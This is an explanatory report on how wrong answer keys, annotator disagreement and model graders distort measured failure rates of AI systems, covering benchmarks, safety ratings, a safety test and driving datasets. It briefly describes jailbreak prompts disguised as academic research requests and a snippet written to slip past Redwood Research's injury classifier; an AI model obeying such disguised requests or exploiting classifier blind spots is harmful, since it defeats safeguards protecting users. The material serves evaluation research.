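For a test with an answer key, we can limit the possible error in the score without estimating A or B. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, and assume that each question has exactly one right answer. Only the wrongly keyed questions can be scored incorrectly, so the score differs from the true accuracy by at most e.

The score is furthest above the truth if the model gives the same wrong answer as the key on every one of them, which makes it too high by e. It is furthest below if the model answers all of them correctly, which makes it too low by e. So

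score − e ≤ true accuracy ≤ score + e

If a model scores 99.9% against an answer key that may be 1% wrong, its true accuracy on those questions could be as low as 98.9%. Its failure rate would then be 1.1% instead of 0.1%, so the score alone can't support a claim of 99.9% accuracy. Testing on more questions from the same source would not reduce this uncertainty, because it depends on the share of wrong answers in the key.

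If exactly 1% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that scores 100% must have answered every one of those questions incorrectly. A model that is 99.9% accurate would score at most 99.1%. When the share of wrong answers in the key is known, a score that is too high therefore suggests that the model has learned the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw the answers in training.

### Independent errors and shared errors

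Where a model falls between those two limits depends on whether its mistakes are related to the mistakes in the key. Suppose first that they are independent, so a question the model can answer is as likely to have a wrong key as one it can't. The false alarm rate is then e. If each question has four options and the model picks at random among the three wrong ones when it fails, it matches a wrong key a third of the time, so the miss rate is e/3.

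Independent errors shrink the recorded gap between two models. By the formula for q, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − A − B, which is about 0.87 if 10% of the keys are wrong. A model that fails on 1% of questions then has a recorded failure rate of 10.9%, and one that fails on 10% has a rate of 18.7%. The better model still has the lower recorded rate, and the gap shrinks only from 9 points to 7.8. But a buyer would think the better model fails a little over half as often as the other, when it really fails a tenth as often.

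A weaker model can outscore a better one if it makes the same errors as the answer key. Suppose the weaker model fails only on the 10% of questions with wrong keys, and gives the key's wrong answer to each. It scores 100%, while the better model still scores about 89%. This is an extreme case, but Northcutt and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among image models.

Shared errors are especially likely when one model's answers are used to grade another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of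 the time, against about 13% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Wrong answer keys probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. This should affect accurate models most, because wrongly keyed questions make up a larger share of their few recorded errors. Kim and colleagues treated the keys as correct, so some of the shared errors they found among the best models may be correct answers.

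They then used one model's answers as the key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. Models from the same company as the one that supplied the key sometimes got significantly inflated scores.

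Adding graders helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. Ten such graders are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, by the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements. Picking graders from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of graders from the same company.

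### Real failures dismissed as noise

False alarms and defective questions make a model look worse than it is, while misses and shared errors make it look better. A model can also look better than it is if people blame wrong labels for all its remaining failures.

Vendrow and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain the remaining errors on fifteen benchmarks where models already scored well. They took random subsets of many of the larger benchmarks and gave each question to several leading models. Then they inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer disagreed with the label, and relabelled or removed the faulty ones. For the reading tests, they also listed alternative acceptable answers, so that a model could write "Salma Hayek" where the key had "Salma Hayek Pinault". They call the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks, on which a reliable model should be able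 to score 100%.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Removed | Relabelled | Share of models' original errors that the benchmark caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | One-step arithmetic | 159 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| SingleEq | One-equation problems | 109 | 9 | 0 | 93% |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 174 | 3 | 3 | 89% |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
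| MMLU, one subject | High school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| BIG-bench, three sets | Logic | 600 | 9 | 0 | 0% to 24% |
| TabFact | Reading tables | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| HotPotQA | Reading | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP | Reading | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| Winograd WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| VQA v2.0 | Questions about photographs | 600 | 352 | not counted | not counted |

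Outside VQA v2.0, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions and relabelled 26, so bad questions outnumbered simple wrong labels by about twelve to one. VQA v2.0 is left out of this count because its photographs come in pairs, and they rejected a pair if either photograph was ambiguous. They put the share of errors in GSM8K at 5% in their introduction, but their own counts, 27 of 300, come to 9%.

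Noise in the benchmark caused most of the errors in eight of the fourteen benchmarks with a figure in the last column. It explained few of the errors on Winograd WSC, where the average model made 16.6 errors before the cleaning and 15.0 after it. Real failures remained even where noise was the main cause. On SVAMP, the average model's errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3, which still leaves a failure rate of about 1.6% on simple arithmetic problems.

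To know whether label noise caused a failure, someone has to examine that failure, because comparing the share of faulty questions with the failure rate isn't enough. In GSM8K, about 9% of the questions were faulty and the average model had got about 3.4% of the questions wrong, yet about half of those failures were real model errors. Models can often give the expected answer to a faulty question, so many of the faulty questions caused no recorded errors.

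Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models available in January 2025, and all made real mistakes. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best overall result. It made no errors on ten of the fifteen cleaned benchmarks, but it got 5 of the 195 remaining Winograd questions wrong.

Some of the failures hidden by wrong labels were systematic. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models nearly always named the first one, and they failed on more than 85% of new questions written to the same pattern. In another problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A developer who attributed the last few percent of errors to bad labels would have missed both patterns,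 even though a user who asked many such questions would have encountered them often.

#### What the cleaning could miss

The reviewers inspected only questions that at least one model had missed. They did not look at a question if every model agreed with a wrong key, or read an ambiguous question the same way as its author. The cleaning is therefore good at finding correct answers marked wrong, but poor at finding errors that all the models share. This is a bigger problem because models often choose the same wrong answer. As far as careful reviewers could tell, every failure reported on the cleaned benchmarks is real, but some answers counted as correct may be wrong.

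The reviewers could also make mistakes. Their work overlapped with Gema and colleagues' review of MMLU on 100 questions, and the two groups disagreed about one. Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert in Gema's group had changed the right answer to that question to a wrong one. That agreement is good, but a 1% error rate in a corrected key would still be too high to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy.

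Small tests are also a problem. One of the cleaned benchmarks has only 100 questions, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% would answer all of them correctly more than a third of the time.

### Humanity's First Exam

The models in that study are nearly two years old, and the best current ones are much more capable. Google DeepMind released a newer test of the same kind on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 easy prompts and reports the results of 18 models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

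The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers wrote new seed questions and kept those that were easy to explain, easy for people to answer and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail each seed at least once in four attempts. Because the seeds were selected partly for these failures, the failure rate on everyday questions in general should be lower.

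Many benchmarks report pass@k, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises as k grows. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know the probability that every attempt succeeds, which is p^k and falls as k grows. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers.

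The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five solved every family at least once. But they passed only 85.8% of families on average when every attempt had to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

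Some gap between 97% and 85.8% is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times in a row. If a model had a 97% chance of success on every attempt at every prompt, it would pass only about 61% of families. The top models did much better than that, so their failures must be concentrated in a minority of families. This partly helps a safety claim, because a developer can look for what those families have in common and restrict the system's use accordingly. But a user whose work resembles one of those families will see a failure rate far above the average.

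#### Could wrong labels explain the remaining failures?

The strict scoring makes the exam more sensitive to wrong keys, since a single one is enough to fail a whole family. If 2% of the prompts had wrong keys, scattered at random, about 7.8% of the families would contain at least one. A model that always answered correctly would then score 98% on single attempts and pass about 92.2% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and 92.4%, so its totals alone can't rule out that nearly all of its recorded failures are label errors. It also solved every family at least once, but that doesn't rule out label errors either, because the success might have come on a prompt with a correct key.

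The researchers' method of choosing seeds could also have let in wrong keys, because a question with a wrong key easily meets the requirement that some model fail it. Unfair coding tasks accumulated in the same way among those that a good model kept failing. Human checks are the main protection against this. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters answered each seed question correctly, which makes a wrong key for a seed unlikely, but seeds make up only a quarter of the prompts. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, so the exam is not good evidence that people would be more consistent than models.

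Comparing models gives firmer evidence. Unless GPT-6.2 Astra made the same mistakes as the answer keys, the families it passed must have had correct keys, because a correct answer fails when the key is wrong. Astra failed 7.6% of the families, so at most 7.6% can have had a wrong key. Gemini 4 Carbon failed 19.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 failed 26.3%, so at least about 12 and 19 percentage points of those, respectively, must be real failures. The same reasoning works for any benchmark on which one model does much better than the rest, but it can't show how many of the best model's failures are real.

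Someone has to examine the best model's failures one prompt at a time to tell whether they come from the model or from wrong labels. A model that always answers correctly will fail a prompt with a wrong answer key on every attempt, whereas an unreliable model will usually fail some attempts and pass others. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind published 112 of the exam's prompts and kept the other 432 private. This stops developers from training on the private answers, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from checking about four fifths of the key.

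## Labelling harm: annotator disagreement and automatic graders

People are less likely to agree on whether a chatbot's reply is harmful than on whether a clear photograph shows a cat. Harm depends on things outside the reply, such as who asked, what they will do with the answer and which harms the developer has decided to count, and careful readers can differ on all of these.

Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on the country. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a safety test covering ten countries, gives the example of a model that suggests chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where the flowers signify death. An annotator who didn't know the custom would label the reply safe. That is an ordinary annotation error, because a better-informed person would have objected. But if two French annotators disagree about whether bad manners count as harm, more information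 won't settle it, and someone has to decide what "harmful" covers.

### Is disagreement an error?

The traditional approach treats disagreement between annotators as error, which a developer can reduce by taking a majority vote. This works only if every reply has a correct label and the annotators' mistakes are independent. Under these conditions, if each annotator labels 80% of replies correctly, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But if most annotators would misunderstand the same reply, hiring more of them makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong label.

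Other researchers treat disagreement as information. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) cites Plank (2022) and Aroyo and Welty (2015) among those who question whether every text has a single true label. On this view, a majority vote discards useful information, because a reply that 40% of people consider harmful gets the same "safe" label as one that nobody objects to.

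Nakamura and his two co-authors tested where annotator disagreement comes from. The three of them, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules. The texts that divided the researchers also tended to divide the models and the crowd workers. When the researchers clarified a vague rule, agreement rose among people and between people and models. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from the texts and the rules, since careless errors would be spread more evenly across the texts and a clearer rule would do little to prevent them.

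The result did not come from safety data, but it suggests that a developer should try rewriting the instructions before paying for more annotators. However, a rule can produce perfect agreement and still make the test useless, for example by counting every reply that contains the word "bomb" as harmful.

The two views can both be right, but about different items. In the sentence-pair study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators withdrew some of their labels and stood by others that still conflicted. It is hard to tell these two kinds of label apart when nobody has asked the annotators to reconsider.

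### The DICES safety ratings

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to measure disagreement about safety, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation, but in the smaller of the two DICES sets, 123 raters in the United States each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

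For the smaller set, the researchers recruited people from three age groups and several racial and ethnic groups. Although they value disagreement, they later removed 19 raters, about 15%, for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 people gave 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". This rule catches many kinds of problem, but it lets mistakes add up. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions, independently each time, they would rate about 15% of safe conversations "unsafe".

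The groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a measure that corrects for chance. When the researchers counted how many people chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The two measures can diverge because a group that answers "safe" nearly all the time will agree often without distinguishing safe replies from unsafe ones. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, and these results show how consistent each group was internally, not how strict it was.

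A larger difference appeared between the crowd and Google's own safety experts. For each conversation, one expert gave a label and a pool of five others verified it. The experts' label conflicted with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A developer using the experts' labels would therefore record a failure rate 26 percentage points higher than one using the crowd's labels for the same replies.

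With about a hundred raters per conversation, random slips should mostly cancel out, so carelessness is a poor explanation for such a lopsided gap. The experts, who write the guidelines that raters follow, may have recognised violations the crowd didn't know about, or applied a stricter standard. The crowd's labels would be errors only in the first case. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items.

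### One reply, three verdicts

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's joke about a minority. Of the 80 raters outside the minority, 20 call the joke unsafe, as do 14 of the 20 raters who belong to it. In total, 34 raters call it unsafe.

A majority vote labels the reply safe. An average scores it 34% unsafe, which a developer can count as 0.34 of a failure. A "worst group" rule uses the verdict of the group that objects most, so it labels the reply unsafe because 70% of the minority object. The choice matters more over a whole test. If 50 of 1,000 replies split the raters this way and everyone agrees that the other 950 are safe, the majority vote counts no failures, the average counts 17, and the "worst group" rule counts 50.

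| Rule | Verdict on the joke | Failure rate over 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | 0% |
| Average | 34% unsafe | 1.7% |
| Worst group | Unsafe | 5% |

A developer who promised a failure rate below 1% would keep the promise only under the majority rule, even though no rater made a mistake. The claim is incomplete until the developer says which rule it used and who the raters were.

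Majority voting suits questions with a right answer that most raters can find. Averaging the ratings is better for estimating how many users will object, if the raters resemble the users. The worst-group rule makes sense when the people harmed are easily outvoted or recognise insults that others miss.

But the worst-group rule is very sensitive to chance. If five groups of 20 people rate a reply, and everyone has the same 40% probability of calling it unsafe, at least one group will produce an "unsafe" majority about 49% of the time, even though the groups don't differ. With groups as small as those in DICES, a developer who applies this rule to single replies will record many failures that reflect who happened to be hired.

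Small panels make majority voting unreliable too. If 40% of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will call it unsafe about 35% of the time, so two developers could follow the same procedure and record opposite labels for the same reply.

### How a safety benchmark is scored

Hiring a hundred people to read every reply is too expensive for routine testing, so developers commonly use a language model as the grader. XL-SafetyBench is one example. For each country, models write requests with an openly harmful purpose, and native speakers choose the best. One Korean request is for instructions on forging a property record to steal tenants' deposits. Another model then disguises the request, in this case as a message from a professor who needs historical examples of fraud for research.

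The model under test receives the disguised prompt and writes a reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the grader, then answers yes-or-no questions about the reply, including whether it is harmful and whether it deals with the request at all. The answers place the reply in one of five classes, three of which count as a successful attack. The attack success rate is then

attack success rate = replies in the three unsafe classes / all valid replies

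This is a failure rate like those in earlier sections, and grader errors distort it in the same way. Among ten leading models tested in early 2026, it ranged from 2.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. The prompts are disguised attacks that had already worked on other models, so these rates don't measure failure in ordinary use.

Class definitions affect the result even when the grader makes no mistakes. A reply that does no direct harm but gives partial or indirect guidance counts as a fully successful attack, and an irrelevant or incoherent reply counts as a failed one. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French model, succeeded only 8% of the time, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Choi and colleagues report such replies separately so that readers don't mistake them for caution.

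*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used. A mild insult and a working recipe for poison can therefore count equally. The benchmarks also typically reported a single figure with no confidence interval, which leaves out the uncertainty from both the number of prompts and the labels.

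### Checking the grader against people

To check GPT-5.2, Choi and colleagues sampled 100 replies from each of seven countries, and one native speaker per country labelled them. The grader and the human agreed on 82.9% of the 700 replies. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

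Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the replies.

The automatic grader and the human annotators disagreed on 17.1% of replies, or about 120. Even if the humans were always right, that figure doesn't show how many disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses, so nobody can use it to correct the attack success rate.

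The grader's errors can't follow the same pattern for every model, because the attack success rates limit how many errors of each kind are possible. The grader marked only 2.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies as harmful, so at most 2.8% can be false alarms. It marked all but 1.2% of Mistral Large 3's replies as harmful, so at most 1.2% can be misses. Anyone relying on Sonnet's low score needs to know how many of the 97.2% of replies that the grader passed were harmful. That can be learned by checking those replies rather than a sample pooled across models.

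The human labels may also be wrong. The annotators knew their countries well, but they were told to lean towards their first impression when unsure. Each country had only one annotator, so nobody can tell how often a second would have disagreed. Some of the 17.1% probably reflects human mistakes or reasonable differences of opinion.

Choi and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 500 of the replies. Gemini's kappa with the human labels was 0.59 and Qwen's was 0.69, but their kappa with each other was 0.84. The researchers take the agreement among graders as a sign that their findings are robust. It also means that the two models often departed from the human labels on the same replies. In those cases, either both models made the same mistake or the human label was wrong, and counting votes among models can't show which.

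### Random flips and a change of grader

Choi and colleagues then simulated how grader errors would affect their conclusions. They randomly flipped labels at rates based on the disagreements they had observed, and repeated this 1,000 times. They also tried higher rates, including doubled rates in five countries. The models stayed in nearly the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged between 0.933 and 0.975 across the settings.

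This is good evidence that random errors wouldn't overturn the ranking. A stable ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't support a claim about how often one of them fails. Like independent errors in an answer key, random flips shrink the gaps between models but on average keep their order. If 17.1% of the labels flipped, Sonnet's rate would rise from 2.8% to about 19%, and Mistral's would fall from 98.8% to about 82%. Sonnet would still look much safer than Mistral, but a claim that Sonnet fails less than 5% of the time would appear false.

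The simulation also assumes that the grader does not systematically favour or penalise particular models, and Choi and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out such bias. It probably couldn't move Sonnet to the bottom of the ranking, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close, at 47.1% and 43.4%. A grader slightly stricter with one of them could reverse their order.

In a test on mathematics problems, changing the grader changed which model ranked first. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned a set of Olympiad problems to create Omni-MATH-2. Five models answered 4,181 of the problems. Two graders, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, then decided whether each answer matched the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading.

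With Omni-Judge as the grader instead of GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the hardest problems was 12 percentage points lower, while Kimi K2 Thinking's was about 4 points higher. The gap between the two models therefore changed by about 16 points, although their answers stayed the same. Randomly flipping grades at a single rate would have moved both scores in the same direction if both models were right more often than wrong.

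Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed to find out which grader was wrong. They set aside 14 cases in which the problem or the answer key was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected a correct answer because GPT-5 had simplified a fraction differently.

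Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate applies only to answers on which the graders disagreed, which made up about 8% of GPT-5's answers. The mathematicians did not check the rest, where both graders could have made the same mistake. GPT-5's total score was almost the same under both graders, so Omni-Judge must have wrongly accepted about as many of its answers as it wrongly rejected. Its errors did not cancel out in this way for Gemini, but a developer who compared only GPT-5's totals would have found nothing wrong with the grader.

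A better grader can also reproduce errors in the answer key more closely. One problem asked for all pairs of whole numbers that satisfy a condition, and the key listed four. GPT-5 answered with a general formula that correctly included other pairs, such as 9 and 2. The grader GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because its instructions said to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge, a weaker grader, accepted it.

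Mathematicians could settle these disputes with a proof, but there is often no equivalent for deciding whether a reply is harmful. A developer who changes graders may therefore get a different failure rate and be unable to tell which figure is right.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

An early attempt to train a classifier with a very low failure rate shows how much such a classifier depends on its labels. In 2021, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research began training a classifier to detect injuries in fiction. A language model would read three sentences of a story and propose a fourth, and the classifier would reject any proposal in which someone got hurt. Fiction was a harmless stand-in for settings in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

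The goal was for the system never to describe an injury. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) was unsure how many "nines of reliability" that meant in practice. Surge AI, which supplied some of the labellers, described the target as "99.999% reliability".

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the classifier on 100,033 snippets, of which human labellers had marked 2,447 as injurious. The final version missed two of these, a miss rate of about 0.08%, but it did so by rejecting snippets very readily, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. That false alarm rate would ruin a measurement of how often injuries occur, but it was acceptable in a filter because the language model could generate another sentence.

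The researchers estimated that about 2.2 in 100,000 outputs would still be injurious after filtering, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.6. They warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger. If the target meant catching 99.999% of injuries, a test with 2,447 injuries was far too small to show that the filter had met it, even with perfect labels.

#### How the labellers decided

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could reliably recognise a failure. They chose injuries partly because non-experts could judge them easily, but defining an injury still took a document full of examples. An injury had to be new, or worse than the earlier text implied, and at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Damage to robots and skeletons didn't count, so labellers had to ask whether harm to vampires or the Terminator did.

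More than 100 people labelled snippets, and Redwood's staff sometimes corrected mistakes. In the training data, 89% of the snippets got only one label. In the test data, two people labelled each snippet and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 391 of the ordinary snippets, or about 0.4%. They disagreed on 10.2% of the snippets that people had written to fool the classifier, so label noise was probably concentrated in the cases that mattered most for safety.

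The labellers disagreed on only 0.4% of snippets, but those 391 disagreements far outnumber the classifier's two recorded misses. Suppose every disagreement concerned a real injury that one labeller had overlooked, and that the labellers overlooked injuries independently. Each labeller would then have missed about 9% of all the injuries, and both would have missed the same injury about 19 times. No third person would have checked those 19 snippets, because the two labellers agreed on them. If the classifier had also missed two of the 19, it would have had four misses instead of two. This is only an illustration, since many of the disagreements were probably about harmless snippets.

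The researchers also reported a mistake of their own. In training, labellers could answer "unsure", which the researchers treated as "injurious" to be cautious. A miscommunication with the company supplying the labels left that option out of the test, so labellers had to choose "yes" or "no". They marked many borderline snippets written to fool the classifier as "yes".

Both of the final classifier's misses on ordinary snippets were debatable. In one, a character tells another, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." The researchers thought this probably implied injury or illness, but noted that the man could have been drunk. They called the other snippet, which hinted that someone had died in a past life, "technically injurious". Under a slightly narrower definition, neither would have counted as a miss.

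The classifier had problems besides borderline labels. After about an hour of trying, one of the researchers wrote a snippet in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the classifier accepted it as free of injury.

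## Annotation errors in driving and medical data

A model's mistake in driving or medicine can injure someone, so a wrong label may do more harm there than in a mathematics benchmark. Auditors have found many wrong labels in both fields, but they checked the data, not what happened on roads or in hospitals. None of the audits below traced a wrong label to an injury.

### How annotators label a street

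A driving system has to locate the objects around the car, so annotators mark them with boxes. In a camera image, an annotator draws a tight rectangle around each object and gives it a class, such as "pedestrian". Many test cars also carry a lidar, a laser scanner that times reflected pulses of light to produce a cloud of points in space. The annotator fits a three-dimensional box around each object's points.

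Annotators can easily overlook an object in a street scene because nobody knows in advance how many there are. When they label a whole photograph "cat" or "dog", they can choose the wrong label but are unlikely to forget to give one. A reviewer can check an existing box at a glance but has to search the whole scene again to find a missing one.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, searched for missing labels in the Lyft Level 5 dataset, a public set of driving recordings labelled by a commercial vendor. They ran an object detector over the recordings and linked its boxes from frame to frame into tracks, each following one object. They then discarded every track that overlapped a human label. Each remaining track came from either an object the annotators had missed or a detector error.

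To tell these apart, their program learned the normal sizes and speeds for each class from existing labels. A "truck" that keeps a truck's size and moves at a plausible speed is probably real, while a box whose volume jumps between frames probably isn't. The program ranked the tracks, and the researchers checked the top ten by hand.

The researchers found unlabelled objects in 32 of the 46 scenes. In those scenes, 69% of the top-ranked tracks were real objects without a label, compared with at most 39% for a simpler hand-written rule. Some of the unlabelled objects were moving vehicles within 20 metres of the car. The count of 32 scenes doesn't show what share of objects lacked a box, so it is not a noise rate. The researchers said the Lyft data had too many errors to count.

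The researchers counted every unlabeled object in only one 15-second scene from their own private data, and found 24. The program ranked 18 of them highly enough for a reviewer to see. In the private data, it also found a motorcycle close to the car. An internal audit had missed the motorcycle because other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

### Counting the missing boxes in KITTI

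KITTI, released in 2012, is one of the oldest public driving datasets still in wide use. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Several people searched each image, and at least 11 others then answered short questions about each box, such as whether it held a real human. The original labels included 896 pedestrians. The researchers found another 228 with no box and 156 whose box fitted badly.

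The number of overlooked pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size for a figure to count, how sure the annotators had to be, and whether KITTI's "don't care" areas were included. These are parts of an image where KITTI's makers knowingly left objects unlabelled. An unlabelled pedestrian there is not strictly an annotation error, because the makers disclosed the omission, but the missing label still matters to any claim that a detector finds every visible pedestrian.

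The same group, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), relabelled all the classes in KITTI and three other datasets, including Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They counted the errors under a loose definition, which includes every object that at least half the annotators recognised, and a strict one, which requires 80% agreement and an object height of at least 40 pixels.

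| Dataset and definition | Missing boxes | Badly placed boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, loose | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
| KITTI, strict | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |
| Cityscapes, loose | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 |
| Cityscapes, strict | 2,229 | 1,318 | 56 |

KITTI's missing boxes fall from 57.4% to 2.4% of the number of original labels when the count is limited to large, clear objects. Missing boxes are therefore the typical error mainly among small, hidden or doubtful objects. Among the large, clear ones, badly placed boxes are more than twice as common as missing ones. The strict count isn't automatically the right one for safety, since small objects are often distant and a fast car needs to detect those early.

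### What an unlabelled pedestrian does to a test

A test compares the detector's boxes with the labelled ones. Two boxes usually count as a match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. An unmatched detection counts as false, and an unmatched label counts as a missed object.

Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in the test images and the annotators boxed 80 of them. Detector A finds all 100. The test counts 80 as correct and the other 20 as false detections, although there is a person in each box. Detector B finds only the 80 pedestrians that the annotators boxed, so it gets a perfect score even though it misses one person in five.

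The missing labels cause false alarms in A's results and hide real failures in B's. They may also lead a developer to make A worse, because the usual way to reduce false detections is to make a detector report only objects it is more confident about, and A would then overlook some real pedestrians.

Training penalises a detector for reporting an object where there is no box, so an unlabelled pedestrian pushes the detector towards treating similar pedestrians as empty street. If annotators mostly miss people who are half hidden, the missing labels are concentrated in that small group, which can do more harm than the same number scattered at random.

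The scores in the 2026 study fit this account. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on KITTI using average precision, a score that rewards finding more objects and penalises false detections. RT-DETR-L, a detector fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 78.5% against the original labels but only 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and moved from fourth place to first. The researchers suggest that the general-purpose models had been finding real objects that were scored as false detections under the old labels. The rankings on KITTI were not stable, although the researchers describe rankings as largely stable across the datasets.

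Both scores are imperfect measures of RT-DETR-L's performance. The new labels cover areas that KITTI's makers chose to leave out, so the model's score fell partly because the test was harder. An expert review also found that even the new labels missed about 12% of KITTI's visible objects.

### Boxes in the wrong place

A lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres in that time. Datasets give all the boxes in a scan the same timestamp, but annotators appear to have fitted each box to points recorded slightly earlier or later. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) estimated how each vehicle was moving and worked out where its box should have been.

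Researchers examined ten sequences from each of three datasets, two of them public, and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed. Nearby vehicles were affected as much as distant ones. For one dataset, Argoverse 2, they chose the sequences with the fastest traffic, so the average error across the full dataset is probably smaller than in their sample.

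Randomly shifting Argoverse 2's test boxes by amounts similar to the real errors lowered one detector's average precision from 30.5% to 26.0%. The detector had led an earlier top model by only 2.3 points. But random shifts could not show the effect of the real errors, which tended to place boxes ahead of the vehicles. A detector trained on those boxes could learn to place vehicles too far forward, and its predictions would be scored as correct on test data with the same error.

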